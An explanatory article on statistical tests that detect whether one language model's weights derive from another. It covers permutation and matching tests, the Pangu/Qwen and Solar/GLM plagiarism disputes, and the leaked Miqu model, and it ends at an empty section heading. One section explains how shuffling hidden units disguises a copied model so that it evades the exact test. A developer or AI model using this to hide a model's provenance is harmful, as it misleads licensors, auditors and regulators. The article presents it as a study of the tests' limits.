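# Independence tests for language models: detecting whether one model derives from another

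## What does it mean for one model to derive from another, and who needs to know?

An independence test for language models uses statistics to assess whether two models were trained separately or share ancestry. Developers often build a new model from an existing one, and some do not disclose it. This can leave traces in the new model's parameters that survive extensive further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) formulates the search for these traces as a hypothesis test. Its tests require the parameters of both models, which anyone can download for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

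### Weights, layers and ways of reusing them

A language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function computes, and large models have billions of them. Before training, the developer sets them to random numbers (the random initialisation), which a computer generates from a starting value called the seed. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model predicts its training text well.

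Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. The attention layer has four main weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. Small normalisation layers rescale the signal along the way, using one weight per channel.

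The MLP layer expands its input into many hidden units and projects the result back. In the common form that Zhu and colleagues analyse, it computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)),

where G and U are matrices with h rows, D is a matrix with h columns, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Hidden unit number i consists of row i of G, row i of U and column i of D. The numbering is arbitrary: reordering the units the same way in all three matrices leaves the output unchanged.

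Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data. Pruning removes layers or hidden units to make a smaller model, usually with more training afterwards to restore performance. Developers can also build a model by copying whole layers from another. The South Korean company Upstage openly built its early model SOLAR-10.7B from Mistral-7B by placing that model's last 24 layers after its first 24. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, recovered this arrangement from the weights alone. Upcycling copies the weights of an ordinary "dense" model into a larger model and continues training. The larger model is typically a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP layers.

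Distillation instead trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, and the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

### The definition of independence

A derived model is one that starts from some or all of another model's trained weights. Independence is defined statistically. Let θ₁⁰ and θ₂⁰ be the starting weights of two models, and let A₁ and A₂ be the procedures that turned them into the finished weights, θ₁ = A₁(θ₁⁰) and θ₂ = A₂(θ₂⁰). Zhu and colleagues treat each procedure as a fixed function that includes everything except the starting weights: the training data and its order, every design decision, and even the random choices made during training. Only the starting weights are random, so if they are drawn independently, the finished weights are statistically independent too, however much A₁ and A₂ have in common.

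Two models trained on exactly the same text therefore count as independent if each started from its own randomly drawn weights. A student model also counts as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights and learned only from the teacher's outputs, but not if it started from a pruned copy of the teacher. This definition of derivation is narrower than what many people mean by copying, and it may not satisfy a developer whose model someone has distilled. But it lets testers work without knowing what data a model was trained on, which outsiders rarely know.

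In another respect, the definition is broader than derivation. Two fine-tunes of the same base model are not independent, although neither derives from the other. The same is true of two models that started from the same seed but were trained separately. Zhang and Goldstein use nearly the same definition, which they call "weight homology". They checked it on four small models of 291 million parameters, trained from two seeds on two datasets. Models with the same seed had clearly matching weights in their embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, while models with different seeds had no significant match. The attention weights of those unrelated pairs did show some block-like patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein take as a sign that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features without any real correspondence between their weights.

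### Licences, audits and regulation

Developers of open-weight models attach conditions to them. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires anyone who distributes a product built on the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and to start the name of any model they make with it and distribute with "Llama 3". From Llama 3.1 onwards, the notice is just "Built with Llama". Zhu and colleagues suggest using their tests to enforce such terms, among other uses, since a developer who ignores the licence is unlikely to disclose where the weights came from. But the Llama 3.1 licence also applies the naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs. Such a model can be independent of Llama by the definition above, so its developer could break the rule without a sound test of the weights detecting it.

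Auditors also need to know a model's origins so they can trace safety problems. Zhu and colleagues point out that once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer easily monitor or moderate its use. If researchers then find a hidden backdoor or a dangerous capability in a popular base model, they need to know which of the thousands of models in circulation descend from it, including those whose documentation omits this.

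Regulators need to know who is responsible for a modified model. The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to meet certain duties, including producing technical documentation and a public summary of the training content. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself, with duties covering only the modification, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Calculating that fraction requires knowing which model was the original.

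Governments that pay for domestic AI also care whether a model derives from another. Nearly half of the models that South Korean developers released in 2026 used Chinese technology as their base, most often Alibaba's, according to *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026). Building on others' technology is ordinary practice in an open ecosystem, but it matters a good deal if the state is funding a model because it is supposed to be home-grown.

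### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5-14B

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that it said it had trained on 13 trillion tokens. Within days a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of upcycling Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The accusation appeared in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a fingerprint, a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that identifies the model and its descendants.

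The fingerprint consists of four sequences of numbers, one each for the query, key, value and output matrices. Each sequence gives the standard deviation of the matrix's entries in every block, from the bottom of the model to the top. To compare two models, one rescales each sequence to mean zero and unit variance and correlates it with the corresponding sequence from the other model. If the models differ in depth, one stretches the shorter sequence by interpolation to match the longer.

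For Pangu and Qwen 2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867 (query), 0.928 (key), 0.939 (value) and 0.973 (output), an average of 0.927. When Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also tried the method on models with known parents. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, had curves almost identical to those of its base. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a smaller dense model, still strongly resembled its parent.

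Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, rejected the claim on 5 July. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, it said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The accusers also cited a copyright line naming the Qwen team that remained in Huawei's published code, as Zhang (2025) described for the technology outlet TMTPost. The lab replied, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, that some basic components did draw on other developers' open-source code and that it had kept the copyright notices as the licences require. The copyright line is weak evidence either way, because code describes a model's structure and how to run it, and a developer can reuse all of it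 but train the weights from scratch. The Decoder reported that the accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site where they had posted it.

The correlation deserves more attention than the copyright line, but 0.927 is hard to interpret by itself. Most pairs in the accusers' own sample had correlations well above zero, so zero is not the natural baseline. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to the variation expected among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If a similar training recipe can produce 0.9, then 0.927 could come from copied weights or from a recipe close to Alibaba's, and twelve models are too few to tell how often a similar recipe would produce a correlation that high.

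The method did better in later tests than this suggests. Zhang and Goldstein ran it on LeaFBench, a benchmark of model pairs with known relationships, where it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged, it detected 99.2% of the related ones. These results support the accusers' case, but the public evidence does not settle the dispute. Good performance on a benchmark does not provide an error rate for one unusual pair outside it, and Zhang and Goldstein class the method among those that produce a similarity score but no true p-value. In a further comparison of 25 models, they listed Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin".

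### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

Six months later a similar accusation arose in South Korea, and this time the accuser's own firm rebutted the evidence. On 30 December 2025 Upstage unveiled Solar Open 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, as its entry in a government programme to develop a national foundation model. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seokhyeon, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko pointed to similar weights in the two models' normalisation layers. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the similarity reached 96.8% in certain sections, while Sionic's later write-up gives the original figure as a cosine similarity of 0.99.

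Upstage responded the next day by disclosing the model's training records in a live-streamed public session. Its chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, called the result a statistical illusion. He argued that the layers in question held about 0.0004% of the model's parameters and that any two language models would score highly on them. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* also reports that Upstage had redone the comparison using Pearson correlation instead and found no match. Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before doing further checks.

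Sionic then published a second analysis in its GitHub repository solar-vs-glm, which supports Kim's statistical argument. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers a and b, and is their dot product divided by the product of their magnitudes, a·b / (|a||b|). Normalisation weights usually start at 1.0 and stay positive in training, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction, whatever their finer pattern. If two long lists have unrelated fluctuations, and the standard deviation of each is a fraction c of its mean, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + c²). When c is 10%, the similarity is about 0.99.

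The Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean, which leaves only the fluctuations around it. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applied both measures to Solar, GLM and two reference models: INTELLECT-3, which its developers made by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed separately. The figures below are for the layer with the highest cosine similarity in each pair.

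| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known fine-tune | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Phi and Solar | Separate developers | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Separate developers | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Averaged over all layers, the centred correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01. Sionic also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case a copied model had its layers in a shifted order. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in matching positions and 0.940 for layers in different positions, so position made almost no difference. INTELLECT-3's developers had not frozen the normalisation weights during fine-tuning, so freezing can't explain its near-perfect match. More than 90% of these values had changed in the first three layers, though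 fewer than 10% had from the fourteenth layer on.

Sionic cautioned that its revised analysis removes the evidence for derivation but does not prove that Solar is independent, because the normalisation weights are such a small part of the model. After withdrawing the first report, Ko had also argued that Solar reused most of GLM's training code. Upstage denied this, saying that developers of major open models do not release their training code. Even if Ko were right, shared code would not make one model derive from the other.

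### The rule in South Korea's programme

Upstage had a lot at stake because the programme required training from scratch. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the programme's guidance defined an eligible model as one whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training, and it excluded fine-tunes of foreign models. In an earlier Digital Today report, critics complained that the government had not spelled out the criteria in enough detail.

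The Ministry of Science and ICT gave a clearer account on 15 January 2026, when it disqualified another entrant, Naver Cloud. Naver had used video and audio encoders (components that convert video and sound into numbers the language model can process) with another developer's unchanged weights. The encoders' licences allowed this, but Naver had not met the minimum requirement of training from newly initialised weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). That requirement is close to Zhu and colleagues' definition, and the ministry applied it even to components of the model.

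Upstage passed. At the ministry's briefing, officials confirmed that every team except Naver had met the requirements on design and weight training, according to a translated transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Experts criticised how Upstage cited its references but considered this an ethical shortcoming, not a reason to fail it. Ten outside specialists reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, which is far more evidence than someone with only two downloaded models usually has. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Upstage was still in the programme after the August round.

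### The null hypothesis and the p-value

Both accusations began with a high similarity score but lacked information about how high two unrelated models would score. Statisticians handle this by stating a null hypothesis, an assumption they then try to reject. Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, written H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂. The test statistic is the number the test computes from the models, such as a similarity score. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.001 means that independent models would produce a score at least this high once in a thousand comparisons, not that there is a one in a thousand chance that the models are independent.

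Each normalisation layer in the Solar comparison has 4,096 weights. If the two models' weights are unrelated and the channels are interchangeable, the centred correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√4095, or about 0.016. A correlation of 0.02 is then unremarkable, with a p-value of roughly 0.1. INTELLECT-3's correlation with GLM is more than sixty standard deviations from zero.

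For Pangu the same approach goes wrong because the assumptions behind the textbook formula do not hold. The formula treats each layer as a separate observation, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads, and two smooth curves can easily rise and fall together by accident. For two models with 48 layers, the formula turns a correlation of 0.5 into a p-value of about 0.0003, yet 0.5 is in the middle of the range that Yoon and colleagues found for most pairs of models. A reliable p-value requires knowing how the scores vary by chance. The most direct way to measure this would be to retrain one of the models many times from new random weights, which would cost far too much for any large model. Zhu and colleagues avoid the retraining by reordering the hidden units of the model they already have.

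## How can two sets of weights yield an exact p-value?

The exact weight test, which Zhu and colleagues developed for what they call the constrained setting, compares the real pair of models with many altered copies of the pair. It is a kind of permutation test, which shuffles data in ways that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true. In a drug trial, for example, a statistician can shuffle the labels "treated" and "untreated" among the patients, because the labels mean nothing if the drug has no effect. In a language model, the tester can shuffle the hidden units of an MLP layer, because their numbering is arbitrary.

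### Why a reordered model is as likely as the original

Let π be a reordering of the h hidden units in one MLP layer, written as a matrix that permutes rows. Applied to the layer's weights θ = (G, U, D), it gives

π(θ) = (πG, πU, Dπᵀ).

Applying the same reordering to the rows of G and U and the columns of D leaves the layer's function unchanged. The tester can use the reordered model in place of a retrained one only under two assumptions about how the developer made the original.

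One concerns the random starting weights θ⁰: reordering them must not change their probability distribution. Standard initialisation schemes satisfy this because they treat every hidden unit in a layer alike. The other assumption, called equivariance, concerns the training procedure A:

A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰)).

In other words, reordering the units and then training gives the same result as training and then reordering. Ordinary training works this way because of how gradient descent updates the weights. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and the result for each unit depends on its weights and the rest of the network, not on its position in the layer. If two units swap positions at the start, each still receives the updates it would have received in its old position, so they remain swapped after every step. The widely used optimiser Adam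 also keeps running averages of past gradients, but these move with the weights. A procedure that set each unit's learning rate according to its position would break the assumption.

Under these assumptions, the developer was as likely to draw π(θ⁰) as θ⁰, and the same training from π(θ⁰) would have produced the reordered model. A tester can therefore shuffle the finished weights to get a model that was exactly as likely to exist as the real one, without any retraining. An MLP layer in a Llama-7B model has 11,008 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has nearly 40,000 digits, so the tester can make as many copies as the test requires. The test requires only that the copies be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds even though the copies are dependent because they all contain the same weights in different places.

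### The permutation test and its guarantee

The tester chooses a test statistic φ that is higher for more similar models and computes it for the real pair, θ₁ and θ₂. The tester then draws T random reorderings, applies each to θ₁ and computes φ again, always against the same θ₂. The p-value is

p = (1 + b + ξ) / (T + 1),

where b is the number of copies that score higher than the real pair, and ξ is a random whole number between 0 and the number of ties. If the real pair beats every copy, p is 1/(T + 1), the lowest possible value. With 99 copies, this is 0.01. (The pseudocode that Zhu and colleagues printed would return 0 in this case, but their theorem and their reported results agree with the formula here.)

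Their Theorem 1 states that if θ₁ meets the two assumptions and θ₂ is independent of θ₁, then p is equally likely to take each of the values 1/(T + 1), 2/(T + 1), …, 1. This is because the real pair and its T altered versions are exchangeable, so the real score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The result holds for any statistic and any training data. Rejecting independence only when p is at most 0.01 therefore gives a false positive for 1% of independent pairs. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the user sets the false-positive rate by choosing the threshold. The choice of statistic affects only the test's power, which is its chance of detecting models that are related.

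A reordering test would have exposed the problem with the first Solar Open analysis, because shuffling the channels of one model would also have produced cosine similarities of about 0.99.

The theorem's only requirement for θ₂ is that it be independent of θ₁. The tester reorders only θ₁'s units, and if the models are independent, θ₂'s weights contain no information about the order of those units. The developer of θ₂ could therefore have used an unusual initialisation, secret data or dropout without changing the false-positive rate. This suits a licence dispute, because a company can use its own model as θ₁ and need not trust the developer it suspects. Anyone else who relies on the result has to accept the company's account of how it trained θ₁.

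Equivariance fails if θ₁ was trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step. The fixed procedure A includes these random choices, so if A switches off unit 7 at some step, it switches off whichever unit is in position 7. The result of training then depends on the order of the units. Zhu and colleagues restore the guarantee by treating A as random and requiring only that A(π(θ⁰)) and π(A(θ⁰)) have the same distribution. Dropout meets this weaker condition if every unit is equally likely to be switched off. The problem matters little in practice for recent language models, because their developers rarely use dropout.

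### Replacing the copies with a formula

The simplest statistic in the paper is the distance between the two models' weights, summed over layers and negated so that closer models score higher. For this statistic, Zhu and colleagues shuffled both the hidden units and the channels that carry the signal between layers. Reaching a p-value of one in a million takes a lot of computation, because a tester must make 999,999 shuffled copies and compare billions of weights for each one. Small p-values are useful to an auditor who checks one suspect against thousands of published models, since a threshold of 0.01 would produce dozens of false alarms.

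Zhu and colleagues avoid the copies with a statistic whose distribution is known in advance for any independent pair. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Compare the units.** Take a matrix with one row per hidden unit from the same layer of each model, and compute the cosine similarity between every row of one and every row of the other. For a Llama-7B layer, this makes about 121 million similarities.
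2. **Match them.** Pair each unit in one model with exactly one unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This is a standard problem, called linear assignment, with efficient exact algorithms. Let π(i) be the number of unit i's partner.
3. **Measure the order.** Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the matching and the original order:

   r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

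   It equals 1 if every unit's partner has the same number, and is near 0 for a random matching.
4. **Convert to a p-value.** Calculate

   t = r √((h − 2) / (1 − r²)),

   and let p be the probability that a variable with Student's t distribution, with h − 2 degrees of freedom, exceeds t.

Fine-tuning adjusts each unit without changing its position, so unit 1 of a derived model usually still resembles unit 1 of its parent more than any other unit, and r is high. For independent models, the algorithm also returns a best matching, but all matchings are equally likely, because all orders of θ₁'s units are equally likely and reordering the units reorders the matching in the same way. The p-value is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for independent models (Theorem 2). The theorem applies to any matrix whose rows change order with the hidden units.

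Zhu and colleagues use two such matrices, the weight matrix U and a matrix of the hidden units' activations (the values they take when the model processes some text). The test is valid for any text, and in the main experiment they used sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Ahmed's *LLM Model Tracing* provides code that runs the test with either matrix on a specified pair of models.

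Each block of the transformer gives its own p-value. Fisher's method combines the values p₁, …, p_L from L blocks into

X = −2 (ln p₁ + … + ln p_L),

and the overall p-value is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2L degrees of freedom exceeds X. The method needs the separate p-values to be independent, which Theorem 3 establishes. One can shuffle the hidden units in one block without affecting the inputs or outputs of any other, so for independent models, the matching in one block carries no information about the matching in another.

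### A worked example with five units

Suppose a layer has five hidden units, and the algorithm matches units 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Then t = 0.9 × √(3/0.19) = 3.58, and with three degrees of freedom p is 0.019. If a second block gives the same result, X is about 15.9, and the combined p-value is 0.003.

Five units are few enough to check the formula by counting. They have 120 possible orders, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. One is the original order, with r = 1, and four swap a single pair of neighbours, with r = 0.9. The true p-value for r = 0.9 is therefore 5/120, or 0.042, more than twice what the formula gives. For a perfect match, the true p-value is 1/120, but the formula gives zero.

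The t distribution only approximates the distribution of Spearman's correlation, so the fast version is not exact in the strict sense of Theorem 1. The approximation improves as the number of units grows, and for a layer with thousands of units the error is negligible at ordinary thresholds. A tester who wanted strict exactness could compare r with the correlations of T randomly drawn matchings, but the p-value could then be no smaller than 1/(T + 1).

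The number of units also explains why the test can give such tiny p-values. With 11,008 units, the correlation for independent models varies around zero with a standard deviation of less than 0.01, so a correlation of 0.1 in one layer gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. A correlation of about 0.35 is enough to reach 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic stores at full precision. With 32 blocks combined, a correlation of 0.07 in each is enough. A p-value this small is overwhelming evidence against independence under the test's assumptions, but it does not measure how much of one model remains in the other.

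### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture and documented origins. All 69 dependent pairs, including separate fine-tunes of the same base, had p-values at the numerical floor for both matching statistics and 0.01 for the distance statistic with 99 copies. The p-values of the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts.

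The results below compare Llama-2-7B with eight of the other models. The first numerical column gives the logarithm of the difference between the two models' outputs, so a more negative number means more similar outputs. The other three columns give p-values, and "floor" stands for 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

| Model | Independent of Llama 2? | Output divergence (log) | Weight distance | Matched weights | Matched activations |
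|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (original) | Yes | −11.10 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.1 | Yes | −10.40 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | Yes | −10.69 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Yes | −8.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | No | −10.87 | 0.01 | floor | floor |
| CodeLlama-7B | No | −10.62 | 0.01 | floor | floor |
| Llemma-7B | No | −10.24 | 0.01 | floor | floor |
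| Orca-2-7B | No | −10.34 | 0.01 | floor | floor |

Models that share a name can derive from different base models. Vicuna 1.1 is a fine-tune of Meta's original LLaMA and Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tune of Llama 2, and the tests clearly distinguish them.

Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest case in the table because it had the most further training. According to *Code Llama* (2023), Meta trained Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code, to make Code Llama. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues then trained Code Llama on 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to make Llemma, as they describe in *Llemma* (2023). Zhu and colleagues give the total as 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's original training budget, but the developers' figures add up to 700 billion, or 35%. With either total, this much specialised training did not raise the p-value above the floor.

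The output comparison did much worse. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the models' next-token predictions. The model closest to Llama 2 in the table is the original LLaMA, which is independent of it. CodeLlama, a derived model, is further from Llama 2 than the original LLaMA and Amber are, and Llemma, also derived, is further away than three of the four independent models, so no threshold could separate derived models from independent ones. Models that learned from similar text can make similar predictions without sharing any weights, and specialised training can change a derived model's predictions substantially. Reordering cannot supply a p-value here either, because every reordered copy has the same outputs as the original and therefore the same divergence.

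Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the raw distance between the weights of related models is sometimes larger than between those of unrelated ones, which made it look unreliable as a test. Zhu and colleagues used the same distance but compared it with the distances for reordered copies, and this comparison classified every pair correctly. They suggest that the permutation test in effect standardises the raw distances. This is plausible, since a model with larger weights tends to be further from every other model, and its reordered copies, whose weights are equally large, tend to be as well.

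Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a shared training recipe could cause a false alarm, the possibility that made the Pangu correlation hard to interpret. They trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 for matched weights and from 0.12 to 0.48 for matched activations, with no sign of a decline as training went on. This is what Theorem 2 predicts for training of any length, although the experiment covered only one pair of models, early in training by current standards.

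### The leaked Miqu model

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral and performed unusually well, so users speculated that it was a leak. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed this, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported. He said that a customer's employee had leaked an old model, and that Mistral had "retrained this model from Llama 2" to serve its first customers quickly.

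Zhu and colleagues later applied the weight-matching test to Llama-2-70B and Miqu, and the p-value was at the numerical floor. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The Miqu result agreed with Mensch's earlier disclosure of the model's origin, so the test was correct for a commercial model whose developer had not meant to publish its weights. The leaked weights had also been quantised, or rounded to save memory, which changes their values slightly but leaves the units in order.

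### Why shuffling a copy defeats the test

The exact weight test works only if the suspect's hidden units are still in their inherited order. Someone who fine-tunes a copied model can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units of every MLP layer afterward, which needs no training and leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The matching algorithm will still pair most units with their true counterparts, because the similarity of two rows does not depend on their positions. But the counterpart of unit 1 may now be unit 8,214, so the matching has no relation to the original order, and r is close to zero. The permutation test also fails because the real pair is now a random reordering like the simulated ones and scores no better than they do.

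Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this by disguising copies of models with several changes that preserve the output, including reordering. For a disguised copy of Llama-2-7B, the p-values were 0.52 for matched weights and 0.32 for matched activations. For a disguised copy of Vicuna v1.5, they were 0.69 and 0.86. Theorem 1 still holds, since it limits only false accusations and allows the second model to be anything. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence of independence if the suspect model's developer had a reason to hide its origin.

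The test also requires both models to have the same architecture, with the same number of hidden units in each layer. That excludes most pruned models and the Pangu dispute, in which one model is a mixture of experts and the other is dense. For disguised weights and mismatched architectures, Zhu and colleagues developed the matching test, which does not rely on the original order but has no provable false-positive rate.

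## What if the copy has been disguised, pruned or partly retrained?

The matching test uses the pairing between rows of two weight matrices in the MLP layer instead of the numbering of its hidden units. The layer computes f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)), where G is the gate projection and U is the up projection. Hidden unit i multiplies a number computed from row i of G by a number computed from row i of U. Someone who reorders the rows of G must reorder the rows of U in the same way, or the layer will multiply the wrong numbers together and its output will change. Shuffling the hidden units therefore preserves the pairing of gate and up rows, even though it changes the numbering.

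### Matching the units twice

The tester runs the same text (Zhu and colleagues used Wikipedia) through both models and records Gx and Ux for every hidden unit in one MLP layer of each. The tester then runs the matching algorithm from the exact weight test twice. The first run uses the gate values to match each unit i of the first model to a unit π_gate(i) in the second, and the second run uses the up values to match it to π_up(i). The test statistic is Spearman's correlation r between the two lists of matches, so π_gate(i) and π_up(i) replace π(i) and i in the earlier formula. The remaining steps are the same as in the exact weight test. If one layer has fewer units, the tester pads it with rows of zeros.

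Suppose someone copies a layer with five units and shuffles them, so that the copies of units 1 to 5 are now in positions 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3. The exact weight test compares this list with the original order and gets r = −0.1, which gives no sign of copying. The matching test pairs the units twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values, and compares the two lists. Here both lists are 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, so r = 1. For an unrelated model, the gate values might give 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 and the up values 5, 4, 3, 1, 2, so r = 0.2.

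Zhu and colleagues tried the test on the disguised copies of Llama-2-7B and Vicuna 1.5 that had defeated the exact weight test, and a disguised copy of another Llama 2 fine-tune. All three had values at the numerical floor when compared with the original Llama-2-7B. The same disguise defeated HuRef, an earlier fingerprint based on products of weight matrices. Its similarity scores were 0.99 to 1.00 for undisguised fine-tunes but 0.03 to 0.16 for the disguised models, about the same as for independent ones. Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo the disguise by calculating the transformation that best aligned the two sets of weights, but this also aligned independent models.

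The test's resistance to disguise depends on an unproven conjecture. Zhu and colleagues believe that, in general, nobody can reorder the gate rows and preserve the output without reordering the up rows to match. They also cannot list every change to a network that would preserve its output. If the conjecture is wrong, the test could miss some copies.

### Why the p-value loses its guarantee

The matching test can't get its false accusation rate by shuffling one model's units, as the exact weight test does. Such a shuffle changes both lists of partners in the same way, so r stays the same. This makes the test robust to shuffling, but shuffled copies can't be used to estimate how r varies by chance.

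The formula for the p-value assumes that the two matchings are unrelated when the models are independent, which could be false. Two models trained on similar text might each develop a unit that responds to French words, for example, with a distinctive pattern in both its gate and its up values. The algorithm would then pair these units in both matchings, even though neither model came from the other. A small amount of such agreement would be enough to produce a low p-value. In a layer with 11,008 units, if the two matchings agreed on 3% of the units and were otherwise random, r would be about 0.03 and the p-value about 0.0008.

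Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the error rate by experiment. Among their 21 Llama-7B models, the 141 independent pairs had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, both for single layers and for whole models. All the dependent pairs had the lowest p-value the test could report. This is good evidence that the test rarely flags independent models as dependent at ordinary thresholds such as 0.01. But 141 pairs are too few to show whether a p-value of one in a million is as rare as it should be. The pairs also overlap heavily, because the 21 models belong to only six families.

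The two OLMo models that differed only in their starting weights and data order are a harder check, because such pairs are the most likely to develop similar units.

| Training tokens | Matching test | Weight distance (exact test) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.809 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.443 | 0.06 |
| 10 billion | 0.343 | 0.93 |
| 18 billion | 0.027 | 0.64 |

Zhu and colleagues judged the matching p-values to be broadly distributed and therefore valid. But the last one would be a false positive at the common threshold of 0.05, and the values fall steadily during training, as they would if the models were slowly developing similar units. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, because at least one of four independent p-values would be this low about 10% of the time, and the weight-distance test, which has a proven error rate, gave two values below 0.1 on the same models. The fully trained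 Llama-type models showed no such decline, but they were not all trained on the same data. Testing more pairs of OLMo models, trained for longer, would settle whether the decline is due to chance.

### Retraining a layer from scratch

A copier could also replace some of the inherited weights. To simulate this, Zhu and colleagues replaced one of the 32 MLP layers in Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tune of Llama 2, with a new layer that had random weights and twice as many hidden units. They trained the new layer for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding layer of Llama-2-7B. They repeated this for each of the other layers.

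The test detected every replacement. The p-value was between 10⁻³²³ and 10⁻⁶¹⁴ for 30 of the layers, 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for layer 32, and about 10⁻²⁶ for layer 31, the weakest result. Retraining had largely failed for layer 31, where the final error was 2.3, while no other layer's exceeded 0.012. Zhu and colleagues argue that if other weights could give the same output but evade the test, retraining would be as likely to find them as to find weights close to the original. It never found any, so such weights may be hard to find. But the experiment replaced only one layer at a time, and no replacement was trained to evade the test.

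The result also makes a positive finding harder to interpret. Each new layer started from its own random weights and learned only from the old layer's outputs, which is distillation on a small scale. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, yet the test linked the new layer to the old one. The test can evidently detect that two layers compute the same function in the same way, even if neither contains the other's weights. In ordinary distillation, the student usually learns only from the teacher's final outputs, so it has much less information about the teacher's inner layers and can organise its own differently. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test on a whole model distilled from a random start, so it is unclear whether the test would flag one.

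### GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

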